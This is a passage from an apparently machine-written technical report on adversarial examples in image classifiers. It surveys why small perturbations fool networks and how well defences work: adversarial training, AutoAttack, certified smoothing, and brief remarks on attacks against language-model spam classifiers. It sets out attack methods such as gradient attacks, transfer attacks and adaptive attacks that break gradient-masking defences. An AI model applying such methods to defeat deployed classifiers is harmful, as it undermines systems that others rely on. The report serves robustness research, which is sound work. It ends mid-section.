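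The usual defence of these attacks is that they measure worst-case behaviour, regardless of who might exploit it. Carlini and colleagues' argument for narrow threat models holds whether or not real attackers compute gradients. Gilmer and colleagues do not rule out this defence, since they direct their criticism at work that claims to improve security. They also accept that learned systems can fail in ways not obvious from their error on held-out data.

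The attack on KataGo is the best support for the reply. Many people had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. Afterwards, people used the strategy by hand to beat KataGo and several other top programs. An attack that took thousands of days of computing time to discover can become practical with little computation once it is published.

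In the stop-sign tests, researchers could infer little from an attack on a research network about whether it would work on a particular car. A carmaker should therefore test the complete car with printed signs, and a company worried about pirated streams should test cropped and refilmed video. Gradient attacks are most useful to a developer who has full access to a model but doesn't know what form an attack will take, because they can reveal failures that ordinary use and random testing have missed.

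## Why small perturbations change a network's answer

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why attacks succeed against almost every network trained in the ordinary way, why the changes look like noise to people, and why changes designed for one network often fool another. In a linear model, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect, but this does not explain why separately trained networks are sensitive to the same changes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that a linear account does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps work better than those that take one large step.

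Researchers have looked for a fuller explanation in the data, in the way networks store features, and in the geometry of the regions that networks assign to each class. These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true of the same network.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

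E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. In slightly simplified form, it is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Suppose certain pixels are brighter than average by 1/255 of their range in every photograph of a cat, and darker by the same amount in every photograph of a dog. Nobody would notice, but a network could separate cats from dogs perfectly by adding up those pixels. An attacker could give any dog photograph the cat pattern by brightening each of those pixels by 2/255. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a pattern like this.

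If real datasets contain such patterns, all three facts follow. Ordinary networks are vulnerable because they use the patterns, the attacks look like noise because the patterns mean nothing to people, and attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on images that all looked mislabelled. The procedure was as follows.

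1. Take a training photograph, for instance of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. One variant assigned each image a wrong class at random. Another used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "frog".

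| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Every training image had a label that didn't match what a person would see in it, so the networks must have learned mainly from the alterations. The alterations therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict the right class there.

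Altering a dog towards "cat" might make it very slightly more like a cat in ways that people could recognise. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that, when the labels are random, a network can get a small amount of accuracy from this resemblance. Under the fixed rule it can't, because a network that learned from visible shapes in those images would call clean dogs cats and score far below 10%.

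To study how attacks transfer from one network to another, researchers trained networks of five designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if attacks transfer through patterns the networks share.

These patterns also occur outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical data, where they also look like noise. They may also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks (trained on attacked inputs with the right labels) do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. Some images will always favour the less accurate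 of two kinds of network, so the size of this effect matters more than its existence.

### Whether the patterns are real features

Calling the patterns "noise" may exaggerate how strange they are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on images altered according to a fixed wrong-label rule, which should have taught it only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have scored below chance. It scored 22–24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, but only 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. So the invisible patterns are partly related to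 visible ones, though the evidence from CIFAR-10 is slight.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only for networks trained on labels. They made one set of images containing mostly robust features and another containing mostly non-robust ones. On each set they trained networks in four ways:

- classifying labelled images;
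- matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning);
- filling in hidden parts of an image;
- removing added noise, as image generators do.

They then fitted a linear probe to each network's activations and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on a network trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under all four methods, while non-robust features preserved as little as 30.7%.

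Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. Their result is good evidence that these patterns are less broadly useful than ears and tails, which help with almost any visual task. It is weaker evidence against the original argument, because classifiers are meant to predict labels, and a pattern can predict the label of a clean photograph without helping a network fill in the photograph's missing parts.

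In the same study, attacks transferred easily between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks had the same design. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because networks learn shared patterns, if the training task has more influence than the design on which patterns a network learns.

Adversarial training also affects how well attacks transfer between networks. Springer and colleagues found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports strong transfer among adversarially trained networks but weak transfer between them and ordinary networks. The results conflict on whether attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer to ordinary ones. If the newer result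 is right, two companies that defend their networks in the same way may become vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Flaws that belong to one network

Some attacks don't seem to use patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and measures how common they are.

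They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far the average output moved between the original image and the altered one, then divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the other copies respond to the altered image much as they would to an image of a different class. A result near 0 means their average output barely changes, so the attack has exploited a flaw specific to the original network's weights.

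The table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as a bug if it scored below 0.1.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The shares depend on the cutoff, and the first falls to 23.1% when the cutoff is 0.01. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum. Even so, attackers who can make only tiny changes often have to rely on a flaw in the individual network, while those who can make larger changes mostly alter patterns that other copies of the network also use.

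This method relies on the assumption that transfer reveals the use of shared patterns, so it can't prove that shared patterns cause transfer. Two further tests provide more independent support. In one, Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured images that they had already attacked. Ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Attacks designed not to transfer produced that label only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to the right answer.

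The other test repeated the mislabelled-image experiment. New networks trained on images from ordinary attacks classified 62.0% of clean images correctly when the labels were random and 33.4% when the labels followed a fixed rule, not far from the original results. When the attacks were designed not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

A change in training also removed many of one network's flaws without making the shared patterns it relied on more robust. Crawford and colleagues used a method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Under attacks of size 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed the same on average, at 0.013 of a pixel's range, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained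 network.

Non-robust features therefore explain many attacks but not all of them. They also don't explain how a network represents these patterns, or why a change that affects one pattern also affects so many others.

### Interference between features

Superposition offers an answer to that question. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in a layer's activation space, and an input contains it with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then

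h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

To read the strength of feature j, later layers can take the dot product of h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over every i other than j.

Features would not interfere with each other if all their directions were at right angles, but a layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. If the layer represents 100 features, some of their directions have to overlap.

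Take a target feature that is absent from an image, and 100 other features whose directions each overlap with it by 0.1. An attacker who raises the strength of each one by 0.05 changes the reading of the target by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Each feature contributes only 0.005. An ordinary image containing just one of these features at full strength would add 0.1. A network can learn to cancel that by subtracting an offset of, say, 0.2 from every reading, but the attack's total effect would still exceed the offset.

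Small changes to many features can add up to a large effect, as small changes to many pixels do in a linear classifier. The target can also respond to unrelated features. An attacker can therefore make a network classify an image as a cat by slightly raising a hundred such features, which would look like noise to a person.

### Testing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a network so small that they knew every feature. The network had to compress a list of 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct it. When most features are absent from most inputs, interference between them rarely does harm, and the network represents more of them. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how rare the features were.

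Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of a network and attacked each by changing its inputs by up to 10% of an average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer to increase superposition also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made the attacks less effective, hiding part of superposition's effect on vulnerability.

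They also tested the relationship in the other direction and found that adversarial training made the small networks represent fewer features per dimension. Of the two networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

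The evidence from a larger network is indirect. Nobody knows all the features in ResNet18, a network for classifying photographs, and Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and it should do this less accurately when more features overlap. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. This fits the theory, but adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct by simplifying them in some other way.

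In the same autoencoders, an attack with many small steps raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, although interference should matter for that attack too.

The two explanations may describe the same change. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network of the same kind 30 strong features and 70 faint ones that an attack could easily overwhelm. Adversarial training removed all 70 faint features and no others at every level of rarity tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to represent.

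The design made this result likely because the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones. With a squared-error loss, failing to reconstruct a faint feature therefore added about 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a strong one. It is still unknown whether adversarial training does the same in a network that classifies photographs.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

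If interference causes the vulnerability, the overlaps between features should predict the form of successful attacks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out these predictions for a small linear network. Its input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recalculate the right answer after every attack and check that it had not changed.

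The network computes h = Ax, where A is a table of weights and h has fewer dimensions than there are classes. It then gives class c the score w_c · h. To make class t beat class s, an attacker wants a change δ that increases the gap between their scores as much as possible. The gap grows by

(w_t − w_s) · Aδ = Aᵀ(w_t − w_s) · δ,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. For a change of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Aᵀ(w_t − w_s). In this network, the evidence for any class c enters h along roughly the direction w_c. The best attack therefore changes that evidence in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), even if class c has nothing to do with s or t.

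Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare this prediction with the changes found by projected gradient descent. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the gradient of the gap between two scores in a linear network is Aᵀ(w_t − w_s) with or without superposition, so an attack that follows gradients was almost bound to find something similar. Removing the superposition was a better test. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. With the number of dimensions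 fixed, adding classes made the network less robust.

The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions, which stay the same when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks can have completely different weights and still be vulnerable to the same attack if their features overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features appeared together in the training data and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each pattern.

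| How features occurred in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In pairs | 33% |
| In a fixed circular order, with neighbours often together | 98% |

The networks each arranged features differently when the features occurred independently, but in nearly the same way when the data imposed a strong structure. This could be why Szegedy and colleagues saw attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, since both halves would contain the same correlations.

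The researchers then studied vision transformers trained on photographs. They added a narrow layer just before the final scores and used the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed the model's answer from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The table shows how well such side effects matched the predictions.

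| Dimensions for the ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The overlaps account for about 79% of the variation in the side effects (0.89 squared) with two dimensions, but only about 3% with ten. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional networks, so overlap between the final classes cannot be the main reason they worked there. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but Stevinson and colleagues knew the directions only in the final layer.

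A network can become crowded without a deliberately narrow layer. In one experiment, increasing weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the activations' effective dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Many widely used networks are also designed with few dimensions relative to what they must represent, such as ResNet-18, which has 512 dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

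Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis consider a stronger claim, that superposition may be the primary cause, but the weaker claim fits the results better.

### Geometric explanations

Other researchers start from the space of possible images. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. About 4% of the area of a square with sides of length 1 lies within 0.01 of an edge, but nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of the same length lies that close to a face. In several theories, researchers use this kind of fact to argue that most images must lie near a boundary between classes, whatever the network has learned.

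*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) offers some experimental support for an effect of dimension. It compares matched sets of images with different numbers of dimensions and finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number rises. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the claim in its title. But the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training makes networks more robust without changing the size of the images.

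Salvatore and colleagues therefore look at the region that a network assigns to a class, which training can change. They collected images from this region by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident that it saw, for example, a cat. The results still looked like noise. They estimated the region's effective number of dimensions from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of these images along perpendicular directions:

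d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The value of d is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of a class.

A region with so many dimensions comes close to almost every image. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, the dimensions it lacks add an average of (3,072 − d)/6 to its squared distance from a random point. That is about 510 if d is 10 and 2 if d is 3,060, while the average squared distance between two random points is 512. If the "cat" region is close to almost every image, a small change can move almost any image of a dog into it.

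Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the images made from noise started to look like horses, dogs and deer. CLIP, like ordinary classifiers, had regions with too many dimensions, more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528. Its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

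This describes the problem vividly, but the measurement is partly circular. If a tiny change is enough to make a network see a cat in random noise, the collected images will be almost the same as the noise they started from, and noise varies equally in every direction. A high d is therefore another sign that small changes fool the network. The comparison of 18 networks also can't show which property causes the other, since adversarial training could produce both.

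Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry directly by training networks one layer at a time and controlling the distance between images of different classes relative to the distance between images of the same class. These networks resisted a one-step attack better than normally trained ones. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the main tests used small greyscale images and the weakest of the standard gradient attacks.

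Geometric explanations account well for how common adversarial examples are and why they look like noise. They account less well for transfer, where an attack made for one network also fools another. If the "cat" regions of two networks both fill most of the space, an attack that reaches one network's region could also fall in the other's by chance, but this does not explain why transfer depends so much on how the networks were trained.

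### What to look for before deployment

Each explanation gives an inspector something different to look for. If a network relies on non-robust features, a list of the recognisable concepts it uses will be incomplete, even if every entry is accurate. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to what it computes, and that methods designed to produce tidy explanations may hide the patterns that matter. An inspector who sees a saliency map neatly outlining a tumour should still ask how much accuracy the network would lose if someone disturbed the faint patterns around it. Finding such a pattern doesn't mean the network is malfunctioning, since the pattern may be helping it classify clean images correctly.

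Finding flaws that are specific to one set of weights requires inspecting the exact network that the developer will release. Training a few more copies can help, because the other copies will usually give the right answer to an image that exploits such a flaw, but it will not help with patterns that all the copies share, since these fool every copy.

Superposition is the most promising of the three explanations for inspection, because some of its predictions can be made without running attacks or using test images. An inspector can calculate the overlap between every pair of classes from the final layer's weights and see which classes an attack is likely to disturb. But low overlap in the final layer doesn't prove that a network is safe, as the ten-dimensional vision transformers show. Checking earlier layers would require a reliable list of their features, and sparse autoencoders may not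 provide one.

The dimension of a class region would be a convenient single number for comparing networks, but estimating it requires following gradients from thousands of random images until the network assigns each one to the chosen class. With the same access and similar computation, an inspector could instead attack real test images and measure the error rate directly.

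## How much robustness defences give and what they cost

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network throughout its training and teach it to answer the attacked inputs correctly. It gives only partial protection. On CIFAR-10, the best published networks trained this way still fail on about a quarter of images under attack, and they make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks do.

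### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner problem is the attacker's, who picks the change δ from the allowed set S, and the outer problem is the developer's, who picks the weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical procedure for each batch of images:

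1. Attack the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 2/255 and a cap of 8/255.
2. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then attack the next batch.

The attack has to start from scratch on every batch because the weights keep changing, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

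The effect on a network is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, where the inner problem has an exact solution. If y is +1 or −1, the score in favour of the right answer is y(w · x + b), and the worst change lowers it by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Adversarial training therefore tries to make

y(w · x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

as large as it can. Take a pixel that is brighter than average by 1/255 in every photograph of a cat. A weight of w on that pixel adds w/255 to the score for "cat", but an attacker with a cap of 8/255 can subtract 8w/255, so the best weight is zero. A cue has to be larger than ε to be worth using. The network gives up its faint cues, as Elimadi's small networks did, along with any accuracy that depended on them.

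Many developers use a loss called TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how far the attack moves the network's output. A larger β puts more emphasis on stability, but only up to a point. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

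Training against a one-step attack takes much less compute than training against a multi-step one, but it can fail without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained this way with a cap of 4/255 classified 87.86% of clean images and 61.58% of attacked ones correctly. With a cap of 16/255, they still classified 74.61% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.44% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 50.51% for slower multi-step training. Because the same procedure can work in one run and collapse in another, a developer has to test each trained network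 against attacks.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other defences change the network or its input so that attacks stop finding errors. Many of them worked only because they gave the attack no useful gradient, a flaw called gradient masking. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences with this flaw from a single conference, according to Talluri.

The toy classifier from the start of the report illustrates the problem. Its cutoff is 0.52, the right answer is "high" above 0.5, and an attacker may move an input by up to 0.1. Suppose a developer tries to defend it by rounding every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input now almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. This makes the classifier look robust, but an attacker who tries different values can move 0.6 to 0.54, which rounds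 to 0.5 and gets the wrong answer "low". The classifier would have got 0.54 right without the rounding, so the defence has made it worse.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If the defence rounds values, a tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, attack a similar network that doesn't round, or use an attack that needs no gradient. If the defence is random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

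More elaborate defences have failed for the same reasons. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean each input before the network classifies it. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and used too few random draws. When they corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Tests can also overstate the robustness of standard adversarial training, since TRADES can mask gradients at some settings.

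### A standard test

Developers who test their own defences have little incentive to find the best attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) reduces that problem by combining four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and one tries random changes using only the network's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network gets it right under all four. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models, it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

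The choice of attack affects measured robustness more for some networks than for others. One network trained with a fast method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% under AutoAttack. For networks like those of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under a 40-step attack and under AutoAttack differs by only about one percentage point. Comparing two defences under a weak attack can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

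RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defended models. Its organisers exclude some kinds of defence that standard attacks cannot test fairly, such as those with zero gradients. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because new defences could adapt to AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, because each is designed for a particular defence.

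Salvatore and colleagues point out that robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Talluri cites a later attack that lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

### What the best models achieve

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust model in each test and the average loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only exact matches.

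| Test and largest change | Models | Best model, clean | Best model, robust | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
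| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. "Total length" is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel reports a loss of 20.21 points for the best model in that test, which implies that the matching ordinary network scores 95.34%. But Bunzel gives 95.34% as that ordinary design's score on CIFAR-10. A similar design scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss only 5.6 points. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is more trustworthy, though it comes from just ten models.

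Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, so it makes 5 mistakes per thousand where the most robust model makes 64. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, and let q be the share of images that someone attacks. The two networks make equally many mistakes when

99.5(1 − q) = 93.6(1 − q) + 75.28q,

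which gives q ≈ 7.3%. If attacks are rarer than that, the robust network makes more mistakes overall. It may still be the better choice if the mistakes an attacker causes are much more harmful than ordinary ones, as they could be in a malware detector. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks defences by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which is only the right measure if attackers alter half of all inputs.

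The most robust CIFAR-10 model combines adversarial training with the *MeanSparse* (2024) add-on. When a value inside the network is close to its average over the training set, the add-on replaces it with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could use. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71% with a network of the same design, so MeanSparse appears to add about one and a half percentage points. It also flattens the gradient wherever it blocks a variation, which can hide weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, so it is useful that AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

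Progress on this test has been slow. The record was 71.07% in 2023, and the newest model on the leaderboard when Bunzel examined it dated from 2024. Wu and colleagues later matched the best robust accuracy almost exactly, with 74.97%, while raising clean accuracy to 95.76%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy of 76.4%, after adding a new final stage to a robust network that scored 74.1% in the same tests. Abrupt choices in the new stage obscure the gradient, so Wang had to design special attacks for it. The score isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, and it would be more convincing if someone else had designed the attacks.

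### How far scale can go

More computation does improve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data, and fitted curves to the results. With high-quality data, the loss under attack followed

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting near it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, so it is a rough guide at best. A better training method could also change the curve.

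They then checked whether the remaining 10% was due to flaws in the networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In a minority of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding all 727 invalid images, which aren't really adversarial examples, raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

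If people would also have recognised every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the curves predict. The agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. A perfect score on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a sensible goal at this size of change, although people could recognise most of the images that the network got wrong.

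The results for text are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to reduce an attack's success rate to 10% on language networks that classify messages as spam. This computation grew with the number of weights to the power of 0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest network to 0.03% for the largest. But these results are for one attack with a fixed amount of effort, and networks trained against a weaker attack did not reach the 10% target at any size.

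Letting a network use more computation on each answer is another possible defence. For models that take both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that the extra computation helps mainly when the attacked images remain close to the training data. This defence therefore supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it.

### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change can alter the network's answer, so a better attack cannot overturn the result. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established in 2019. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

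Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If p is more than one half, no change to the image with a total length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, as in the accuracy lines for ImageNet.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered one. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, most of the noisy copies could have come from either version, so the network's answers to them can't change much. In the worst case, the boundary of the winning class is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, and p falls to

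Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a change with Euclidean length (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, three times the certified radius. Changing each value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers about 2.7/255 per pixel value for the small image and 0.4/255 for the large one, which is less than half of one brightness step.

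More noise increases the radius for a given p, but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers both p and accuracy. The user also cannot measure p exactly. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993. That limits the radius to 0.95 when σ is 0.25, and certifying one image takes 100,000 runs of the network.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It does not cover cropping or a large sticker, because the total length of these changes is far greater than R. Other certified defences use software that checks a network's calculations directly, but this software can have bugs. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established checking programs.

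### Whether the accuracy cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some problems force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. They used a simple invented dataset, to which we can add the following numbers.

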